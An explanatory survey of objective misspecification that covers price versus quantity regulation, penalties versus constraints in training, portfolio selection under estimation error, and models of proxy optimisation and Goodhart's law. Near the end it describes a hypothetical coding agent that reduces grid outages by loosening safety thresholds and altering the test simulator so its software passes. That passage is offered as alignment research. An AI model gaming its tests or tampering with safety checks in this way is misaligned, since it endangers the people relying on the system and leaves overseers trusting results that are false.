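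Newell and Pizer noted that a threshold, such as the melting of polar ice, could change the answer if it were close enough. Karp and Traeger (2018), in *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed*, raised a different objection, which applies even when marginal damages are nearly flat. A cheaper way to cut emissions lowers costs now and in later years. Later emissions then fall, so a ton emitted today does less harm than it otherwise would. Today's emissions should therefore fall by less than they would under a fixed tax. Errors about costs and errors about benefits are therefore linked, and the regulator should worry about both.

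When errors in marginal cost and marginal benefit are correlated, the formula in Weitzman's original paper subtracts their covariance, divided by C″, from Δ. If benefits are almost flat, regulating by quantity is then better when marginal benefit shifts by more than half as much as marginal cost. Using realistic figures for carbon dioxide, Karp and Traeger found that either method could be better, depending partly on how fast new technology spreads.

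All these averages need a probability distribution for costs. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty*, argues that current knowledge of the climate may not justify one. A regulator without a distribution might try to do as well as possible in the worst case. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, studied a regulator who knows the average benefit that a person's vaccination brings to others, but not which people bring the most. A subsidy might miss those people, whereas a mandate reaches everyone. Even if this regulator can use any price schedule, the best policy is a minimum quantity for beneficial goods or a maximum for harmful ones. If the regulator knows that the most eager buyers also bring the most benefit to others, a uniform subsidy is best.

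### A price with a penalty for missing the target

Regulators don't have to choose one extreme. In *Optimal Rewards for Economic Regulation* (1978), Weitzman looked for the best payment schedule when each firm's payment can depend only on its own output. When the cost and benefit functions are quadratic and the errors satisfy a regularity condition, the best payment is a price plus a quadratic penalty:

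payment = pq − ½w(q − q̂)² + constant

The penalty adds w to the curvature of the producer's objective, so output misses q̂ by α/(C″ + w) instead of α/C″. A weight of zero gives a pure price, and a very large weight gives a fixed quantity. If the errors are independent, the best weight equals the curvature of benefits, −B″, which a pure price leaves out of the producer's objective.

In the example with C″ = 0.1, the best weight is 1. The standard deviation of output falls from 10 to about 0.9, and with a single producer the loss falls to zero, because the producer now responds to costs exactly as a fully informed regulator would. The weight does not have to be exact. Halving it gives a loss of about 0.32 and doubling it gives a loss of about 0.10, compared with a loss of 0.45 under a fixed quantity. Any weight above 0.45 gives a smaller loss than the fixed quantity.

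The scheme is less exact with several firms, because each firm's best output depends on what the others produce. Weitzman found that the weights should generally be larger when firms' costs tend to rise and fall together, since the firms would otherwise all overshoot or undershoot at once.

A simpler combination is a fixed price with a floor and a ceiling on quantity. Weitzman (2018) pointed out in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* that the best such combination must do at least as well as a pure price or a pure quantity, because both are special cases of it. But Newell and Pizer remarked that regulators rarely if ever used such hybrids.

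### Penalties and constraints in machine learning

Developers face a similar choice when a model must meet a requirement, such as a limit on its size or on how often it gives unsafe answers. They can add a penalty to the score that training minimises, which works like a price, or they can make the requirement a constraint. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien argue in *Position* (2025) that a penalty with a fixed coefficient is often the wrong default when the requirement is non-negotiable.

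If the problem is convex, the right coefficient is the constraint's multiplier, though developers rarely know it in advance. Problems involving neural networks are not convex, and they may have no right coefficient. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate this with a single number x between 0 and π/2. The task is to minimise cos x while keeping sin x at or below some limit, say 0.5. The answer is x = π/6, where cos x is about 0.87. With a penalty, the developer minimises cos x + c sin x instead. For any c below 1, the result is x = π/2, where sin x is twice the limit. For any c above 1, it is x = 0, where sin x is well below the limit but cos x rises to 1. The penalised objective is concave, so its minimum is at one end of the range, and a small change in c around 1 can move it to the other end.

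The same problem appeared in a small classification task, where the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave averages between about 50% and 54%, and the other six gave 75% or more. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a coefficient that hit the target, but each attempt takes a full training run. In another example, where half of a network's parameters had to be zero, the search took seven runs.

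Their alternative is to adjust the coefficient during training, raising it while the model violates the constraint and lowering it when there is slack. This method met the 70% target at 15 of 20 adjustment speeds and reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the closest penalty that met the requirement. In effect, the developer keeps changing the price until the quantity is right. Weitzman assumed his regulator could not do this, and noted that the choice between price and quantity would not matter if planners could adjust continually and producers responded at once.

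A constraint also makes the requirement easier to check. Raising the permitted rate of unsafe answers is a visible decision, whereas lowering a penalty coefficient can look like routine tuning. But Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties may suit soft preferences with no clear threshold. They also accept that a model can meet a constraint on its training data and violate it on new data, a problem that penalties share.

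Their criticism does not apply to penalties imposed only on violations. According to *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026), a penalty proportional to the violation can give exactly the constrained answer once its weight is large enough, whereas a quadratic penalty generally does so only as its weight goes to infinity. In the cosine example, penalizing only the amount by which sin x exceeds 0.5 gives the right answer for any weight above about 1.73.

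Constrained training is not yet routine, and Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, found no standard, widely accepted method for it. Without damping, plain coefficient adjustment fails to converge even on the cosine example. Bosák, Kliachkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Penalty-Barrier Method for Constrained Machine Learning*, developed a method that matched or outperformed the leading alternative. They found that even with 9,900 constraints, constrained training took at most 1.3 times as long per pass through the data as ordinary training with a penalty. But they also constructed a problem with only two parameters on which their method and the established ones all failed to satisfy the constraints and could end up arbitrarily far from satisfying them.

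The caps on selection loss derived earlier assume that the chosen decision is feasible, so they do not apply when training fails in this way. When the feasible set has a simple enough shape, Ramirez and colleagues recommend enforcing it directly, for example by moving the parameters back to the nearest allowed point after every step.

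## Portfolio selection with estimated returns and risks

Investors can enforce limits on their holdings far more easily than developers can constrain a neural network during training. They also have decades of price records, so researchers can choose a portfolio using only past data, hold it for a year and measure what the errors in the objective cost.

In 1952 Harry Markowitz treated the choice of a portfolio as a quadratic optimisation problem. Let w list the share of the investor's money in each asset. These shares, or weights, add up to 1. A negative weight is a short sale, in which the investor borrows an asset, sells it and must buy it back later. Let r list the expected returns, and let V be the covariance matrix. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the returns, and its other entries show how strongly each pair of returns moves together. In mean-variance selection, the investor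 maximises:

rᵀw − ½γwᵀVw

Here wᵀVw is the variance of the portfolio's return and γ is the investor's aversion to risk. This is the quadratic model with H = γV, so a flat direction is a change in the portfolio that barely affects its risk. An error in an expected return changes the slope of the objective. An error in V changes the curvature and also changes the slopes in proportion to the positions, so errors in estimated risk do more harm as positions grow.

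### Why near-duplicates lead to huge positions

Suppose two stocks have the same expected return, each has a volatility (the standard deviation of its yearly return) of 20%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.98. The best portfolio puts half the money in each. Buying more of one and selling the other adds little risk, because the difference between their returns has a volatility of only 4%.

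If γ is 4 and the investor overestimates the gap between the two expected returns by 2 percentage points, the error moves 0.02/(4 × 0.04²) = 3.125 times the investor's money from one stock to the other. The investor then puts 362.5% of the money into one stock and shorts 262.5% of the other. The added risk is as bad as a certain loss of 3.1% a year. With a correlation of 0.5, the same error would move only 12.5% of the money and be equivalent to a certain loss of about 0.1% a year.

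Estimation errors can cost as much with less correlated stocks as with near-duplicates. Four years of past returns typically give an error of 2 points in the gap when the correlation is 0.98, and 10 points when it is 0.5. The 10-point error moves less money, 62.5%, but also costs 3.1% a year. The losses are equal because the error in an estimate from past returns shrinks along with the curvature. If the forecasts instead come from an analyst whose errors are equally large for every pair of stocks, the near-duplicates cause most of the loss.

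When the investor knows V and estimates r from T years of past returns, the expected loss with n assets is (n − 1)/(2γT), regardless of how the assets are correlated. With 25 assets, five years of data and γ = 4, this loss is 60% a year.

Best and Grauer (1991) and Chopra and Ziemba (1993) are standard references on this sensitivity. Jagannathan and Ma (2002), in *Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios*, show how bad it can be. Their 25 assets were large groups of US stocks. Every April from 1968 to 1998, they used the previous five years of returns to find the portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio, which is the expected return above the risk-free rate per unit of risk, and held it for a year. The short positions averaged about 37 times the money invested, and the returns had a standard deviation of 44% a month. Banning short sales reduced the standard deviation to 5.6% and raised the realized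 Sharpe ratio from 0.06 to 0.45, only slightly above the 0.41 from splitting the money equally.

Because expected returns are hard to estimate, much of the research ignores them and looks for the portfolio with the lowest variance. The errors then come only from the covariance matrix, but 500 stocks have about 125,000 distinct variances and covariances. If an investor estimates them from 60 months of returns, at least 441 independent combinations of the stocks will appear to have exactly zero risk. They appear riskless only because there are too few data to reveal their risk. An optimiser that can sell short will use these combinations to build a portfolio with no estimated risk.

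### Why a wrong constraint can help

Some extreme positions are correct. Green and Hollifield argued in 1992 that such positions arise largely because one factor, roughly the market as a whole, drives most of the movement in stock prices. A stock's beta is its sensitivity to that factor. Suppose one large group of stocks has a beta of 0.8 and another has a beta of 1.2. Diversifying within each group removes most of the risk that doesn't come from the market. Putting 300% of the money into the first group and shorting 200% of the second removes the market risk. If the betas were 0.9 and 1.1, the positions would be 550% and −450%.

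Studies had found that a ban on short sales often improved portfolios chosen from estimates, although on this view the ban rules out the best portfolio and should increase risk. Jagannathan and Ma explained how both could be true.

When there are no limits on the weights, every stock adds equally to risk at the minimum-variance portfolio, by the same reasoning as for the fixed budget of hours. Under a ban, a stock held at zero may add more than the others. Its multiplier, λᵢ, is the excess. If V̂ is the estimated covariance matrix and **1** is a column of ones, the condition is:

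V̂w = λ₀**1** + λ

Now subtract λᵢ + λⱼ from the estimated covariance of each pair of stocks, and 2λᵢ from each variance:

Ṽ = V̂ − λ**1**ᵀ − **1**λᵀ

The weights add up to 1, and λᵀw is zero because only stocks with zero weight have a positive multiplier. So Ṽw = V̂w − λ = λ₀**1**, which is the condition for minimum variance when short sales are allowed. Banning short sales therefore gives the same portfolio as reducing some of the covariances and allowing short sales.

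Suppose that two stocks, A and B, have volatilities of 20% and 25% and an estimated correlation of 0.9. Their variances are 0.04 and 0.0625, and their covariance is 0.045. Without limits, the minimum-variance portfolio has 140% in A and −40% in B. If short selling is banned, it has 100% in A, and the multiplier on B is 0.045 − 0.04 = 0.005. The altered matrix has a covariance of 0.04 and a variance of 0.0525 for B, so the correlation falls to about 0.87. The minimum-variance portfolio for this matrix has 100% in A even when short selling is allowed.

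Whether the ban helps depends on the true correlation. The table shows each portfolio's volatility when the investor estimates a correlation of 0.9 and gets both volatilities right.

| True correlation | Lowest possible | Short sales allowed | Short sales banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 19.8% | 22.2% | 20.0% |
| 0.8 | 20.0% | 20.9% | 20.0% |
| 0.9 | 19.5% | 19.5% | 20.0% |
| 0.95 | 18.0% | 18.8% | 20.0% |

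The ban makes the portfolio half a percentage point worse if the estimate is right, but 2.2 points better if the true correlation is 0.7. Jagannathan and Ma argue that the highest estimated covariances are more likely to be too high than too low, and that an optimiser tends to short stocks with high covariances. The ban has the effect of reducing those estimates. Statisticians call this kind of adjustment shrinkage, because it pulls extreme estimates towards the average.

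An upper limit on each weight has the opposite effect, raising the covariances of stocks whose risk looks unusually low. Jagannathan and Ma also proved that, when returns are normally distributed, the altered matrix is the maximum-likelihood estimate among matrices whose minimum-variance portfolio obeys the limits. Their proofs for the case with upper limits contained an error, which Jagannathan, Ma and Zhang later corrected in *A Note on "Risk reduction in large portfolios"*. The formula for the altered matrix had left out a term that lowers every variance and covariance by the same amount. Because the weights sum to 1, this term changes every portfolio's variance equally, so the minimum-variance portfolio stays the same and the original propositions still hold.

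Roncalli (2010), in *Understanding the Impact of Weights Constraints in Portfolio Theory*, works through an example with four assets. Without constraints, the portfolio weights are 72.7%, 49.5%, −20.5% and −1.8%. A ban on short positions changes them to 65.5%, 34.5%, 0 and 0. The ban has the same effect as lowering the volatility of the third asset from 25% to 22.4% and that of the fourth from 30% to 27.5%. The constraint on the fourth asset has the larger multiplier, even though that asset's short position was much smaller than the third's. The size of a forbidden position is therefore a poor guide to how much the ban alters the estimates.

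### How the ban performed

Jagannathan and Ma tested their explanation on simulated returns whose true covariances they knew. They roughly matched the spread of betas to that of stocks on the New York Stock Exchange, so the true minimum-variance portfolio contained short positions and the ban excluded it. The table shows how the ban changed the true volatility of portfolios chosen from the sample covariance matrix, which is computed directly from past returns.

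| Stocks | Months of data | Effect of the ban on volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | −16.8% |
| 30 | 360 | +7.6% |
| 30 | Unlimited | +10.0% |
| 300 | 360 | −25.0% |
| 300 | Unlimited | +79.4% |

For 300 stocks, the ban increased volatility by almost 80% with perfect information but reduced it by a quarter with 30 years of data. The ban began to do harm once there were about 120 months of data for 30 stocks, or 450 months for 300. Few investors have 450 months of relevant data, and covariances may change over such a long period.

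For their main test on real returns, they picked 500 large US stocks at random every April from 1968 to 1998. They estimated the covariances from the previous 60 months, chose the minimum-variance portfolio and held it for a year. They compared several ways of estimating the covariances, including factor models, which attribute them to a few common influences, and a shrinkage method developed by Olivier Ledoit. The shrinkage method takes a weighted average of the sample covariance matrix and the one implied by a one-factor model.

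| Covariance estimate | Volatility, short sales allowed | Volatility, short sales banned |
|---|---|---|
| Sample matrix, monthly returns | No unique portfolio | 12.4% |
| One-factor model | 11.7% | 12.6% |
| Three-factor model | 11.4% | 12.4% |
| Ledoit's shrinkage | 10.8% | 12.3% |
| Sample matrix, daily returns | 10.6% | 12.3% |

The ban on short sales made the crude monthly estimate usable. The resulting portfolio was much less volatile than an equal split among the 500 stocks, which had a volatility of 17.5%. It was also about as good as the portfolios that more sophisticated estimates produced under the same ban. But with each of those better estimates, the ban raised volatility by 8% to 16%. The best results came from using a better estimate and allowing short sales.

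The ban also hurt performance when the assets were the 25 groups of stocks, whose covariances are easier to estimate. It lowered the minimum-variance portfolio's Sharpe ratio from 0.60 to 0.46. So Green and Hollifield could be right about the true covariances even though a ban often helped in practice.

### A limit on total positions

A ban on short selling is the strictest form of a limit on gross exposure, which is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. Under a ban, gross exposure is exactly 1. If it can be at most c, the short positions can add up to at most (c − 1)/2 of the investor's money. A limit of 1.6, for example, allows 130% in long positions and 30% in short ones.

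Fan, Zhang and Yu (2012), in *Vast Portfolio Selection With Gross-Exposure Constraints*, proved that such a limit caps the damage from estimation errors. Let a be the largest error in any single entry of the covariance matrix. For any allowed portfolio, the error in its estimated variance is:

|wᵀ(V̂ − V)w| ≤ ΣΣ|V̂ᵢⱼ − Vᵢⱼ||wᵢ||wⱼ| ≤ a(Σ|wᵢ|)² ≤ ac²

Let w\* be the allowed portfolio with the lowest true variance and ŵ the one with the lowest estimated variance. The earlier limit of 2ε on the loss then applies, with ε = ac²:

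true variance of ŵ ≤ true variance of w\* + 2ac²

As with the earlier limit on the sum of absolute levels, only the largest error affects the bound. The exposure is squared because variance is quadratic in the weights, so doubling c quadruples the bound.

The number of stocks affects the bound only through a. Fan and colleagues showed that, under fairly mild conditions, a for the sample covariance matrix grows in proportion to √(log p/n), where p is the number of stocks and n the number of observations. With n fixed, going from 500 stocks to 2,000 multiplies the number of covariances by 16 but raises this expression by only about 11%.

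The bound covers only selection loss, but a tighter limit also has an exclusion cost. To compare the two, Fan and colleagues simulated a year (252 days) of returns on 500 stocks. The next table gives results from *Asset Allocation and Risk Assessment with Gross Exposure Constraints for Vast Portfolios*, a longer draft of the paper, first circulated in 2008. The last two columns are medians over 101 simulations that used the sample matrix.

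| Limit on gross exposure, c | Lowest possible volatility | Actual volatility | Estimated volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no short sales) | 6.47% | 6.49% | 6.45% |
| 2 | 3.27% | 3.39% | 3.06% |
| 3 | 1.87% | 2.57% | 1.15% |
| 4 | 1.69% | 2.85% | 0.46% |

Estimated and actual volatility begin to diverge at a limit of about 2. Actual volatility keeps falling until the limit is about 3 and then rises. Estimated volatility keeps falling and reaches zero when there is no limit. An investor who watched only the estimate would therefore keep loosening the limit long after doing so had begun to increase actual volatility.

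These figures also show why Fan and colleagues consider a complete ban too tight. With a limit of 1, selection loss is only 0.02 percentage points, but the best allowed portfolio is almost 4.8 points more volatile than the best portfolio overall. Raising the limit to 2 adds about 0.1 points of selection loss but narrows that gap by 3.2 points. The simulated returns resemble those of whole industries, which are less volatile than single stocks, and Fan and colleagues note that this makes a looser limit workable.

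The gain was smaller with real stocks. Every month from 2003 to 2007, the test used 400 stocks drawn from a pool of 1,000 US companies. The covariances were estimated from two years of daily returns, and the chosen portfolio was held for a month.

| Limit on gross exposure, c | Volatility, sample matrix | Volatility, factor model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no short sales) | 9.7% | 9.5% |
| 1.5 | 8.9% | 8.6% |
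| 2 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| 2.5 | 8.6% | 9.1% |
| None | 14.4% | 9.2% |

With the sample matrix, the best of these limits reduced volatility by 5.8 percentage points compared with no limit, and any limit from 1.5 to 2.5 gave almost the same result. The ban alone achieved about four-fifths of that reduction. With the factor model, having no limit was slightly better than the ban.

Investors can also choose the limit c from the data. Fan and colleagues suggest setting aside the most recent returns, using the earlier ones to choose a portfolio under each of several limits, and keeping the limit whose portfolio has the lowest volatility in the later period. They recommend repeating this over several periods, because a single short test is unreliable.

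### Concentration and better estimates

A ban on short sales tends to leave a portfolio with few assets, just as the cheapest diets contain few foods. Jagannathan and Ma's portfolios based on the sample covariance matrix held an average of 24 of the 500 stocks. In *Understanding the Long-Only Minimum Variance Portfolio*, Gunther, Kercheval and Sowunmi (2024) applied three covariance estimates to the 1,000 largest US stocks in the first half of 2022 and got portfolios of between 51 and 66 stocks.

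They also proved that if a single factor accounts for all the covariances, the portfolio contains exactly the stocks whose betas are below a threshold. The weights don't depend on the betas of the excluded stocks, so an error in one of those betas does no harm unless it moves the beta below the threshold. Similarly, an error in a food price doesn't change the diet unless the error is large enough.

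An investor can reduce concentration by capping each weight. In Jagannathan and Ma's test, a cap of 2% raised the number of stocks from 24 to about 60 and volatility only from 12.4% to 12.9%. But caps may alter the covariance matrix in ways the investor would not choose. Roncalli calculated the altered matrices for portfolios of 50 large European stocks with a ban on short sales and a cap of 5%. In some periods, more than 30% of the correlations changed by over 10 percentage points. The limits also weakened the market factor relative to the smaller ones, which Roncalli found disturbing because shrinkage methods normally strengthen the main factors and weaken the rest. He suggests that investors calculate the altered matrix and check whether they believe it.

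A more direct remedy is to improve the estimates. When Fan and colleagues used a factor model in their simulation instead of the sample matrix, a limit of 4 gave an actual volatility of 1.82%, close to the minimum of 1.69%. The factor model had an advantage because the simulated returns came from a model of the same form.

Gurdogan and Shkolnik (2024), in *The Quadratic Optimization Bias Of Large Covariance Matrices*, studied which parts of the estimate matter most. They assumed that a few factors have variances that grow in proportion to the number of assets. In this setting, an optimiser without limits tries to build a portfolio with no exposure to the factors. Let the columns of B be the true factor directions, those of B̂ the estimated ones, and z the direction that holds every asset equally, all of length 1. When there are many assets, the chosen portfolio is roughly proportional to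 z − B̂B̂ᵀz, which appears to have no factor risk. Its true exposure is:

Bᵀ(z − B̂B̂ᵀz)

Gurdogan and Shkolnik divide this by the length of z − B̂B̂ᵀz and call the result the quadratic optimization bias. The excess variance depends on the square of this bias multiplied by the variance of the factors. Adding assets increases the factors' variance, so the gap between the chosen portfolio and the best one widens unless the bias shrinks.

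Gurdogan and Shkolnik proved that the bias does not shrink when the factors' directions come straight from the sample matrix and the number of observations is fixed. Errors in the factors' variances matter much less, although many shrinkage methods focus on correcting them. They also derived a correction to the directions that makes the bias vanish as the number of assets grows. It only has to remove the error that the optimiser would exploit, so it doesn't require an accurate estimate of every direction. Their theory does not yet cover inequality constraints such as a ban on short sales.

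Recent studies confirm that constraints still help a lot when the estimate is poor. In *Large covariance matrix estimation with factor-assisted variable clustering* (2025), a ban reduced the volatility of portfolios based on the sample covariance matrix from 29.5% to 8.7%. The average return also fell, from 13.1% to 7.6%, but return per unit of risk almost doubled.

Good estimates still matter when short sales are banned. Ovalle, Laird and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Minimum-Variance Portfolios*, derived formulas for portfolios without short sales when the assets fall into separate correlated groups. The formulas show that these portfolios can still be very sensitive to errors in the covariances. Shrinking only the unstable links between assets led to lower volatility and less trading than standard methods did.

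In *Exploiting Common Volatility Dynamics in High-Dimensional Portfolio Selection*, Ammon and Heinz (2026) looked for better ways to forecast the volatility of each S&P 500 stock. With only 120 months of data, a model that assumed the same pattern of change for every stock did better than more flexible ones. Without limits on the weights, it reduced portfolio volatility by 20.2% compared with a standard shrinkage method. It also gave the lowest volatility under a ban on short sales. Under limits on borrowing or trading, a version with a separate pattern for each industry did marginally better. Jagannathan and Ma had found that the choice of estimate made little difference under a short-sale ban, but these results suggest that investors can gain from better estimates even when they keep the constraint.

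## Objectives that leave out things people value

Many objectives leave out things people value altogether, whereas an investor who badly misjudges a stock's return may still have the stock in the objective. A company that recommends videos, for example, can easily count clicks but can't easily tell whether viewers spent their time well. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled what happens when an optimiser keeps pursuing an incomplete objective.

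In their model, people value L attributes of the world, but the stated objective includes only J of them, where J < L. More of any attribute is better, but all the attributes draw on a shared resource. A state s, which lists the level of each attribute, is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where the function C increases with every attribute. Each attribute also has a lower limit. The optimiser changes the world gradually, and the score on the stated objective eventually approaches the highest value the resource allows.

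The stated objective does not depend on the omitted attributes, so changing them does not directly affect its value. But they share a resource with the attributes it includes, so the optimiser can increase the objective by lowering the omitted attributes and using the freed resource on the included ones.

### Why omitted attributes fall to their floors

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if any process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor in that state. If one were still above its floor, the optimiser could lower it slightly without changing the stated score, then use the freed resource to raise an included attribute. That would raise the stated score, so the process would not have settled.

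This outcome isn't always bad. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two attributes, x and y, whose total cannot exceed 5. True utility is x + 2y, but the stated objective includes only y. The optimiser sets x to its minimum, which is also the best choice under the true objective.

The second theorem gives a condition under which the harm can be unlimited. For every utility level u, the set of states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and are worth at least u, ignoring the floors, must be compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction either breaks the constraint or brings utility below u. If the condition holds, optimizing any incomplete objective that is continuous and rises with each included attribute eventually brings true utility down to u or below, however low u is, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low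 enough.

The proof uses the same exchange as before. It starts from the state with the highest stated score among those worth at least u. If an omitted attribute is above its floor, the optimiser can lower it and use the freed resource to raise an included one. This raises the stated score, so the stated optimum must be worth less than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved the converse, that if the condition does not hold, the guarantee fails for some incomplete objective.

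Diminishing returns can be enough to satisfy the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. If utilities and costs add up across attributes, the condition holds when, as each attribute increases, its sensitivity never rises and eventually approaches zero, and every attribute's marginal cost stays above some fixed positive amount.

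### An example with four attributes

Suppose four attributes share a total of 4, and true utility is the sum of their natural logarithms. The sensitivity of utility to an attribute at level s is 1/s. The best allocation gives each attribute 1, for a utility of 0.

The stated objective, ln s₁ + ln s₂, includes only the first two attributes. If every attribute has a floor of b, the optimiser reduces the third and fourth to b and raises the first two to 2 − b each. True utility is then 2 ln(2 − b) + 2 ln b. The last column of the table shows the results when the objective includes three attributes.

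| Floor, b | Stated utility, two included | True utility, two included | True utility, three included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.81 | −0.58 | −0.23 |
| 0.1 | 1.28 | −3.3 | −1.5 |
| 0.01 | 1.38 | −7.8 | −3.7 |
| 0.001 | 1.39 | −12.4 | −6.0 |

Lowering the floor b from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 0.09 to stated utility but takes 4.5 from true utility. As b approaches zero, stated utility levels off at about 1.39 while true utility falls without bound. Including a third attribute in the stated objective roughly halves the loss but doesn't limit it.

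The shared total creates this harm. If each attribute had its own limit of 1, the optimiser would gain nothing by lowering the third and fourth. In the earlier result, a fixed total of working hours reduced the loss from errors, but there the error shifted the slopes by a constant amount and left the curvature correct. Leaving out an attribute removes its curvature too. If only the slopes at the best allocation were wrong, the quadratic model predicts that the optimiser would take 0.5 from each omitted attribute and stop, for a loss of 0.5. Without the curvature, it keeps taking from each omitted attribute until it reaches the floor.

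The loss has no upper limit without the floor, even though the shared total stops any attribute from changing by more than 4. This is because the slope error is 1/s, which grows without limit as an omitted attribute shrinks. With a floor of b, the slope error is at most 1/b, and leaving out two attributes overstates utility by at most 2 ln(1/b). By the earlier argument for the cap on selection loss, the optimiser can't lose more than that maximum overstatement, which is about 9.2 when b is 0.01.

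A designer could impose a higher floor than the natural one, and it would not have to be precise. A floor of either 0.5 or 1.5 on the third and fourth attributes gives a loss of 0.58, and any floor between those values gives a smaller loss. At 1.5, the entire loss comes from the floor excluding better outcomes. But the designer must know which attributes need a floor. If the third has a floor of 0.5 but the fourth can still fall to 0.01, true utility ends at about −4.2.

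### Why the objective looks good at first

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a recommendation system. The designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. The stated objective includes revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure than well-being. In their simulation, true utility rose, levelled off and then fell. The same happened with every other pair of attributes.

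The harm in this example is limited. The highest possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5, and optimising the stated objective gives about 14.1. Pushing an omitted attribute below zero would not improve the stated objective, because a negative level also has a positive square and would use up some of the allowance.

The discussion under the forum post *Constructing Goodhart* contains a simpler example of the same rise and fall. (Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.) True utility is x + y, the stated objective is x, and the feasible set is a disc. If the disc is x² + y² ≤ 2 and the optimiser starts at x = 0 and y = 1, it can raise x to 1 without changing y, which raises true utility from 1 to 2. It is then at the edge of the disc and can raise x further only by lowering y. It ends at x ≈ 1.41 and y = 0, where true utility is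 about 1.41.

Inside the disc, raising x with y unchanged always raises x + y, so x is an excellent guide. Someone who tested the objective only while there was resource to spare would find no fault with it. At the edge, raising x means lowering y, and the stated objective leaves out that loss.

The post explains why real systems may start near such an edge, using the example of a nail factory that managers judge by the number of nails it makes. People quickly adopt changes that improve one thing without making another worse, so the changes that remain tend to involve trade-offs. Pushing for a higher count then reduces the nails' size or strength, though it may still help at first if the factory had been making too few nails. If the moulds were a random size, which they usually aren't, making them smaller to increase the count would be as likely to improve the nails as to spoil them.

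The decision that an objective guides also matters. Adding machines affects only the number of nails, so the nail count is a good basis for deciding how many machines to buy. The shape of the mould affects both the number of nails and their size, so a factory that chooses a mould by nail count may produce tiny, useless nails.

### When the result is worse than doing nothing

The second theorem applies only if a floor is low enough, so the compactness condition alone does not show that optimisation will make things worse. Neth's example has two attributes with floors of zero and the limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is x + y, and the stated objective is x. The optimiser ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. If it starts with 2 of each attribute, true utility rises from 4 to about 4.25, but if it starts with 3 of each, true utility falls from 6 to about 4.25. The compactness condition holds in both cases,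 and in both the result is well below the best possible total of about 6.64.

Neth also objects that this condition excludes any true utility with a lowest possible value. Rescaling utility to have a minimum, while keeping the ranking of states the same, doesn't change what the optimiser does. It would still neglect the same attributes, so compactness can't be the underlying cause of the failure.

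Neth proposes two other conditions, which depend only on how people rank the states. Under "Minimal Balance", every best state has at least one omitted attribute above its floor, so the optimiser must end in a state worse than the best. "Actual Balance" requires that some omitted attribute is currently above its floor, and that every feasible state with this attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. The optimiser then does worse than if it had done nothing.

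We can check the second condition, Actual Balance, in the four-attribute example. Suppose the included attributes start at 0.5 and the omitted ones at 1.5, which gives a utility of −0.58. Actual Balance then holds if the floor is below about 0.3. But the optimiser does harm with any floor below 0.5, because it lowers both omitted attributes and the condition accounts for only one. The condition is therefore sufficient for harm but not necessary. Like the theorems, it applies to the final state and can't be used to work out how soon the harm begins.

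Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume the optimiser can change each attribute separately as long as it stays within the feasible set. In practice, many things people value rise and fall together. If advertising revenue depends on a healthy community, an objective that includes only revenue will protect the community to some extent. This protection may weaken if a more capable optimiser finds a way to raise revenue without keeping the community healthy.

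### Holding the omitted attributes fixed

The simplest remedy in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* is to forbid any change in the attributes that the stated objective omits. The stated objective is then true utility with those attributes held at their present levels, so any gain in it is an equal gain in true utility.

Suppose the four attributes start at 0.2, 0.8, 1.5 and 1.5, for a true utility of −1.02. With the last two fixed, the optimiser divides the remaining total of 1 equally between the first two, which raises true utility to −0.58 with no selection loss. The remaining gap of 0.58 from the optimum is the exclusion cost of not being able to reduce the third and fourth attributes, which are above their optimal levels.

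Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the rule is hard to enforce, because the robot must avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. Researchers have tried restricting changes to the world as a whole, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult to do reliably.

Adding protections one at a time, as problems appear, may not be enough. Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding agent that manages software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Because most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the software still passes. A designer could forbid both actions after discovering them, but there are too many other possible failures to list in advance.

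They also proved a lower bound on how much information a safe objective must contain. The bound grows with the information needed to identify one safe outcome and with the number of alternatives needed in case the agent can't reach the first ones. For the coding agent, they suggest it could be millions or billions of terabytes. The basic theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, which is too pessimistic. They extended it to groups of outcomes with the same value and argue that the requirement would probably remain enormous. They left more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

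### Updating the objective

Another remedy is to revise the objective at regular intervals while letting the optimiser change the omitted attributes. This can't guarantee any benefit if the optimiser may waste resources. In the worst case, it could destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in an included one, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the optimiser is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to raise an included one. They also assume that utility is concave, cost is convex and both are smooth. At each update, the designer includes the J attributes with the highest sensitivities. Near the current state, any rise in the stated score then also raises true utility, because resources move from less sensitive attributes to more sensitive ones.

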